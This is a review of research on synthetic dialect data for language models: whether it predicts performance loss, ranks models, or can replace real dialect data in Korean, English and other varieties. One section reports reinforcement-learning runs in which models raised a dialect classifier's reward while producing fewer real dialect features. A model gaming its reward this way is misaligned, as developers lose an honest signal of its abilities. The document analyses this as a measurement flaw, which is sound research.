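Artificial dialects are useful only if results on them also hold for dialects that people speak and write. Researchers have claimed that artificial dialects predict how much a model's performance drops on a real dialect, that they rank models and training methods in the right order, and that training on them can replace training on real dialect text. These claims need separate tests because, for example, an artificial dialect could lower every model's score by ten points more than a real dialect does and still rank the models correctly.

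### Predicting the size of the loss

In 2024, Bafna and colleagues measured the loss on 19 real languages and dialects. They had BLOOMZ-7B1 translate real test sentences into English and plotted each variety's loss at its estimated noise rates, next to the curves from artificial dialects. The table gives results for 11 of the 19.

| Variety | Standard language | Function-word rate | Content-word rate | BLEU, standard | BLEU, variety | Loss |
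|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magahi | Hindi | 0.70 | 0.14 | 56.4 | 41.5 | 26.5% |
| Awadhi | Hindi | 0.67 | 0.15 | 56.4 | 37.0 | 34.4% |
| Maithili | Hindi | 0.81 | 0.20 | 56.4 | 28.4 | 49.7% |
| Danish | German | 0.98 | 0.50 | 41.3 | 16.4 | 60.3% |
| Icelandic | German | 0.99 | 0.75 | 41.3 | 4.1 | 90.0% |
| Occitan | French | 0.88 | 0.57 | 57.3 | 38.4 | 33.0% |
| Malay | Indonesian | 0.46 | 0.19 | 60.0 | 53.0 | 11.7% |
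| Galician | Spanish | 0.71 | 0.22 | 42.9 | 47.0 | −9.6% |
| Najdi Arabic | Modern Standard Arabic | 0.02 | 0.02 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 12.6% |
| Moroccan Arabic | Modern Standard Arabic | 0.60 | 0.32 | 55.3 | 50.2 | 9.3% |
| Iraqi Arabic | Modern Standard Arabic | 0.32 | 0.09 | 55.3 | 24.2 | 56.3% |

Bafna and colleagues conclude that the real languages generally follow the same trends as the artificial ones, but they give no measure of the fit. The fit looks reasonable for the relatives of Hindi and German. Icelandic has the most changed vocabulary and the largest loss, and Maithili has the largest loss among the relatives of Hindi. Magahi and Awadhi have nearly the same rates, but their losses differ by eight points. Two artificial dialects made at the same settings could easily differ that much.

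In the published figures, the correlation between the content-word rate and the loss is about 0.60 across all 19 varieties, but close to zero without Danish, Swedish and Icelandic. Pooling the relatives of six standard languages is a harsh test, because BLOOMZ is better at some of the standard languages than others. Still, the curves seem useful for distinguishing close relatives from distant ones, but not for predicting the loss for a particular dialect.

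Predictions from artificial dialects can be far off, as Occitan shows. All four of its noise rates are similar to those of Danish, yet BLOOMZ's performance fell by 33% on Occitan and 60% on Danish. Changing every listed ending in an artificial dialect lowered its performance by 50–70%, so Occitan's rate of 0.73 for endings should by itself lower it by about 37–51%. The actual loss was smaller, even though most of Occitan's function words and over half its content words also differ from French.

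The Arabic results fit the general trend worst. Of the eight Arabic varieties, Moroccan has the most changed content words but the smallest loss, while Iraqi has low rates of change and the largest loss. The paper attributes outliers such as Iraqi to traces of the language in the training data, but such traces would make the loss smaller than expected, not larger. Both the explanation and the trend would make sense if someone had accidentally swapped the Iraqi and Moroccan scores in the table, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

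### Why real dialects can be easier than predicted

Bafna and colleagues expected real languages to lie above the curve for any single kind of change, because a real language differs from its standard in several ways at once. But many lay below the curves for function words and content words.

Bafna and colleagues' explanation is that BLOOMZ's training already covered some of the words counted as changed, such as Occitan *cambiar*, but could not have covered an artificial dialect's invented words. They therefore treat the difference between the real and artificial results as an indication of how much a model gains from training on several languages and from traces of the dialect in its training data.

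That interpretation assumes that the artificial dialects are otherwise as hard as real ones. But distorted names and impossible spellings make the artificial text harder, and unchanged grammar makes it easier. The difference between the two results combines all these effects.

A more direct test would generate an artificial dialect at all four of a real language's rates and compare BLOOMZ's losses on the artificial and real text. Bafna and colleagues generated such text, but only to show that it looks plausible. They suggest that the curves can predict a dialect's scores on other tasks, but this has not been tested on real dialects, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a newer model.

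### Ranking models and training methods

Ziems and colleagues compared artificial dialect questions with versions that native speakers corrected. For Indian English, speakers rejected about a third of the Multi-VALUE output. They rewrote those questions or took out the mistakes, which left 5,289 of the 6,825 altered questions in dialect. The table gives F1 scores on the full set of questions for two models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019).

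| Model | Training questions | Artificial Indian English | Speaker-corrected Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard American English | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| BERT | Artificial, features of all dialects | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| BERT | Artificial Indian English | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| RoBERTa | Standard American English | 76.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa | Artificial, features of all dialects | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| RoBERTa | Artificial Indian English | 80.3 | 80.5 |

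The six systems rank in the same order on both sets of questions. Ziems and colleagues conclude that the artificial questions are reliable for comparing training methods, because a method that helped on them also helped on the corrected ones.

The sizes of the effects are less reliable. On standard questions, the ordinary BERT scored 77.2 and the ordinary RoBERTa 81.8. Their scores fell by 6.4 and 5.7 points on artificial questions, but by only 4.9 and 4.1 on questions corrected by speakers. The benefit of training also looks too large on artificial questions. Training on artificial Indian English raised BERT's score by 4.3 points on artificial questions and 2.8 on corrected ones. Training on the features of all dialects raised RoBERTa's score by 3.6 and 2.0. The gains probably differ because the models learned patterns in the program's output that the speakers later removed.

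Ziems and colleagues suggest that the artificial text has more dialect features than some speakers use, so they treat a score on it as a lower bound on performance in the real dialect. The results support their suggestion about dialect features, since the corrected set has 77% as many dialect questions as the artificial one and the losses on it are 72–77% as large.

The lower bound is less certain because the speakers started from the program's output. They could remove a wrong construction, but they had little reason to add Indian vocabulary or spellings to a question that was already acceptable. Multi-VALUE doesn't change vocabulary or spelling, so questions that speakers wrote from scratch might be harder than the artificial ones.

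The Chicano English results provide little evidence about the ranking. The artificial and corrected scores differ by at most 0.1 points, but the rules changed only about a fifth of the questions, and both models lost less than a point. Comparing two old models on one informative dialect is also an easy test. Current models often differ by only a point or two on dialect text, and it is unknown whether artificial questions would rank them correctly.

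### Replacing real dialect data

Finding out whether artificial text can replace real text requires training one model on each and testing both on real dialect. Most training experiments don't do this. Mitsumori and colleagues, for instance, never trained their system on real dialect speech. They also had only about 250 test recordings for each Japanese dialect, which is few for judging the effect on a single dialect.

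Han (September 2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, made the full comparison for Korean with the recent model Qwen3.8-27B. Korea has large collections of dialect speech, but their licence forbids sharing them. It lets researchers publish a model trained on the collections but not the training text, so nobody else can repeat the work. Artificial text could get around this restriction.

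Han trained one copy of the model on 8,600 real dialect examples and others on artificial ones. To make the artificial examples, Han extracted words and endings typical of each region from the licensed collections. A language model wrote sentences in standard Korean, and a program then replaced some of their words with regional forms. The test had 1,000 real items, 200 for each of five regions (Gangwon, Gyeongsang, Jeolla, Chungcheong and Jeju), and covered three tasks:

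- **Comprehension:** rewriting a dialect sentence in standard Korean.
- **Identification:** choosing the region that a sentence comes from.
- **Generation:** rewriting a standard sentence in the dialect of a given region.

Han's measure, the recovery rate, is the share of the improvement from real data that artificial data also achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{artificial}} - s_{\text{untrained}}}{s_{\text{real}} - s_{\text{untrained}}}$$

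In comprehension, for example, training on real data raised the chrF score from 50.69 to 80.14, and training on artificial data raised it to 69.45. Artificial data therefore recovered 63.7% of the gain from real data (18.76/29.45). The table shows the best model trained on artificial data, which used 26,600 examples, about three times as many as the model trained on real data.

| Measure | Untrained | Artificial data | Real data | Recovery |
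|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, chrF | 50.7 | 69.5 | 80.1 | 63.7% |
| Comprehension, exact matches | 2.2% | 11.6% | 24.7% | 42% |
| Identification, accuracy | 24.7% | 74.6% | 79.4% | 91.2% |
| Generation, chrF against a human sentence | 45.2 | 59.0 | 64.2 | 72.4% |
| Generation, dialect words | 0.034 | 0.133 | 0.141 | 92.3% |
| Generation, words from the right region | 0.103 | 0.688 | 0.593 | 119.3% |

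Artificial data was nearly as good as real data for identifying a region, where a few typical words can be enough. It was much worse for comprehension, with the clearest gap in the share of sentences the model got exactly right.

Increasing the artificial training text from 8,600 to 26,600 examples raised identification accuracy from 63.7% to 74.6% but did not change the comprehension score, so the gap in comprehension remained. Training on the larger set also took three times as many steps, and this longer training may explain part of the improvement in identification.

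More realistic text did not help much either. When the language model wrote conversational sentences instead of formal ones, the program could apply its regional words about twice as often, but the scores changed less than they did between two training runs with different random seeds.

The regional words in Han's artificial text came from the licensed collections, where someone had already matched dialect words with standard ones. A dialect without such a collection would need another source for its word list, so Han's result doesn't mean that artificial text can make up for missing dialect data.

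The test may also favour real data, because its items come from the same collections as the real training examples. To check this, Han wrote six new sentences and asked both models for versions in all five regions. The model trained on real data gave the same sentence for every region for a formal customer-service message. Overall, its outputs were distinct in 77% of cases, compared with 97% for the model trained on artificial data. However, it better preserved the original sentence when converting to dialect and back (93% against 83%). Six sentences are too few to support a firm conclusion.

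### A score that shares its words with the generator

The last two rows of the table come from a score that counts how many words in the output are on a list of words typical of a region. By this measure, artificial data did better than real data at producing words from the right region, with a recovery of 119.3%.

Han distrusted the list because its words came from the same source as those in the artificial training text. The program could produce all 12,790 forms on the list for Jeju, and every form listed for the other four regions. The model therefore scored higher for using exactly the words it had learned from its training text. On sentences by real speakers, recovery was 72.4%, and no model trained on artificial text beat the one trained on real data.

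To test this explanation, Han withheld 20% of the regional words and endings from the program that generated the training text. Han then trained a new model on 8,600 examples and compared it with an earlier model trained on the same number of examples made with the full list. The table shows each model's recovery, scored only on the withheld 20%.

| Measure | Program used all words | Program used 80% of words |
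|---|---|---|
| Dialect words, withheld list | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Words from the right region, withheld list | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Comprehension | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identification | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Generation, against a human sentence | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The model almost never produced regional words that were missing from its training text, so it had learned specific dialect words rather than a general ability to write dialect. Its comprehension did not decline. The small improvements in the last three rows are no larger than the differences between two random seeds. A second model, trained on a different sample of 8,758 examples, gave nearly the same result, with 8.4% for dialect words.

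The separation was imperfect, since in 2.8% of the training sentences a word still triggered the score because its ending was on the withheld list. These leaks should raise the score, so they are unlikely to explain the drop. The two models also shared only about two thirds of their source sentences, so the missing words are not the only difference between them.

Han also proposed a statistic for this kind of overlap, called metric–construction coverage (MCC). It is the share of the words on the scoring list, $V_{\text{eval}}$, that the program can produce, $V_{\text{construct}}$:

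$$\text{MCC} = \frac{|V_{\text{eval}} \cap V_{\text{construct}}|}{|V_{\text{eval}}|}$$

The original list has an MCC of 1. Han made new lists of 1,168 words per region from words in the test sentences, including both words the program knew and words it didn't. For each level of overlap, Han drew 200 lists and used each one to score the same stored outputs.

| MCC | Median recovery | Range covering 95% of the lists |
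|---|---|---|
| 0 | −54.8% | −191.4% to 9.5% |
| 0.25 | −0.9% | −70.4% to 40.9% |
| 0.50 | 32.8% | −7.9% to 63.9% |
| 0.75 | 58.6% | 30.2% to 79.6% |
| 1 | 84.8% | 73.7% to 96.8% |

The model and its sentences stayed the same throughout, so the change in the result from −55% to 85% came only from the word list. A negative value means the model used fewer of the listed words than the untrained model did. The estimates at low overlap are very uncertain, partly because even the model trained on real data used few of the words on those lists, so the difference that the recovery formula divides by was only a third as large as at full overlap.

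Han also did not have people rate the sentences, so it is unknown which model writes the more natural dialect. The comparison with a human sentence has the usual problem that a good translation may use other valid dialect words. Han tested one model family, with few repeated runs. The regional words involve no changes in word order, so the results provide no evidence about artificial grammar.

### When a model learns to please the dialect score

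The same problem occurs in English when developers use a dialect score for training. In July 2026, Painter, Srirag and colleagues tried in *DiaLLM* to make three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, better at Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They first trained the models on about 20 million tokens of real English from 18 varieties. They then taught one group of models to follow instructions using standard English answers, and another group using answers that Multi-VALUE had converted into one of the three dialects.

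Training on the real dialect texts and the ordinary answers was not enough to make the models write in dialect, even when it improved their benchmark scores. Llama's score for telling varieties of English apart rose from 38.9% to 59.3% after this training, while Gemma's fell from 59.4% to 26.4%. Features of Indian English stayed nearly absent from the models' own answers until they were trained on the converted answers.

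Training on the artificial answers did change what the models wrote. For Llama, two annotators per variety compared answers from the dialect-trained model and an ordinary instruction-trained one. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect-trained model more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. An automatic search of all three models' answers found at least one typical feature in 37.7% of the Indian English answers, 10.0% of the Northern British ones and 3.3% of the Australian ones. The search recognized only a limited set of features, so the true shares are probably higher.

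Painter and colleagues then tried to strengthen the dialect with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and received a reward for each, based mostly on how many dialect features a classifier detected. The classifier had learned these features from text that Multi-VALUE had converted.

GRPO gave all three models the highest classifier scores, but a search that did not use the classifier found fewer dialect features in Qwen's and Llama's answers after GRPO. The rate fell from 2.34 to 0.87 per 1,000 tokens for Qwen and from 1.51 to 1.24 for Llama. As with Han's word list, the score and the training text drew on the same inventory of features, so a higher score did not mean more dialect by an independent measure.

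The human ratings support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. When annotators chose the most dialectal of three Llama answers, half of the votes for Indian English went to DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. However, the two annotators for Indian English picked the same answer only 12% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. They were not dialect specialists, and there were only 25 prompts.

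### When a language model writes the training data

Dialect text written by a language model can only be as good as the model's knowledge of the dialect.

Li and de Wynter tested this in March 2026 by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to judge whether an answer met their six criteria for a good dialect answer. One version trained on examples labelled by people. Another trained on 1,000 examples written and labelled by whichever language model had done best in each variety. The table gives the judge's accuracy on 203 test items.

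| Variety | Before training | Machine-written examples | Human-labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire English | 85.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| West Frisian | 73.6% | 77.2% | 80.2% |
| Cornish English | 55.7% | 46.3% | 63.1% |

The machine-written examples helped for Yorkshire English and West Frisian, though less than human-labelled ones. For Cornish English, they made the judge worse than it was without training. Li and de Wynter conclude that such data helps only where models already do well, and can do harm elsewhere. Dialects with the least real data are therefore the least able to benefit.

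The low quality of the Cornish examples may not be the only cause, because the judge improved on West Frisian even though language models wrote it worse than Cornish English. Annotators had also agreed less about Cornish English, so the correct answers in its test were less certain.

Judging an answer is also a different task from translating a dialect or writing in it, so the Cornish result does not show that machine-written text would harm those skills. It doesn't apply directly to the noisers either, because they change sounds and endings without relying on a language model's knowledge of the dialect.
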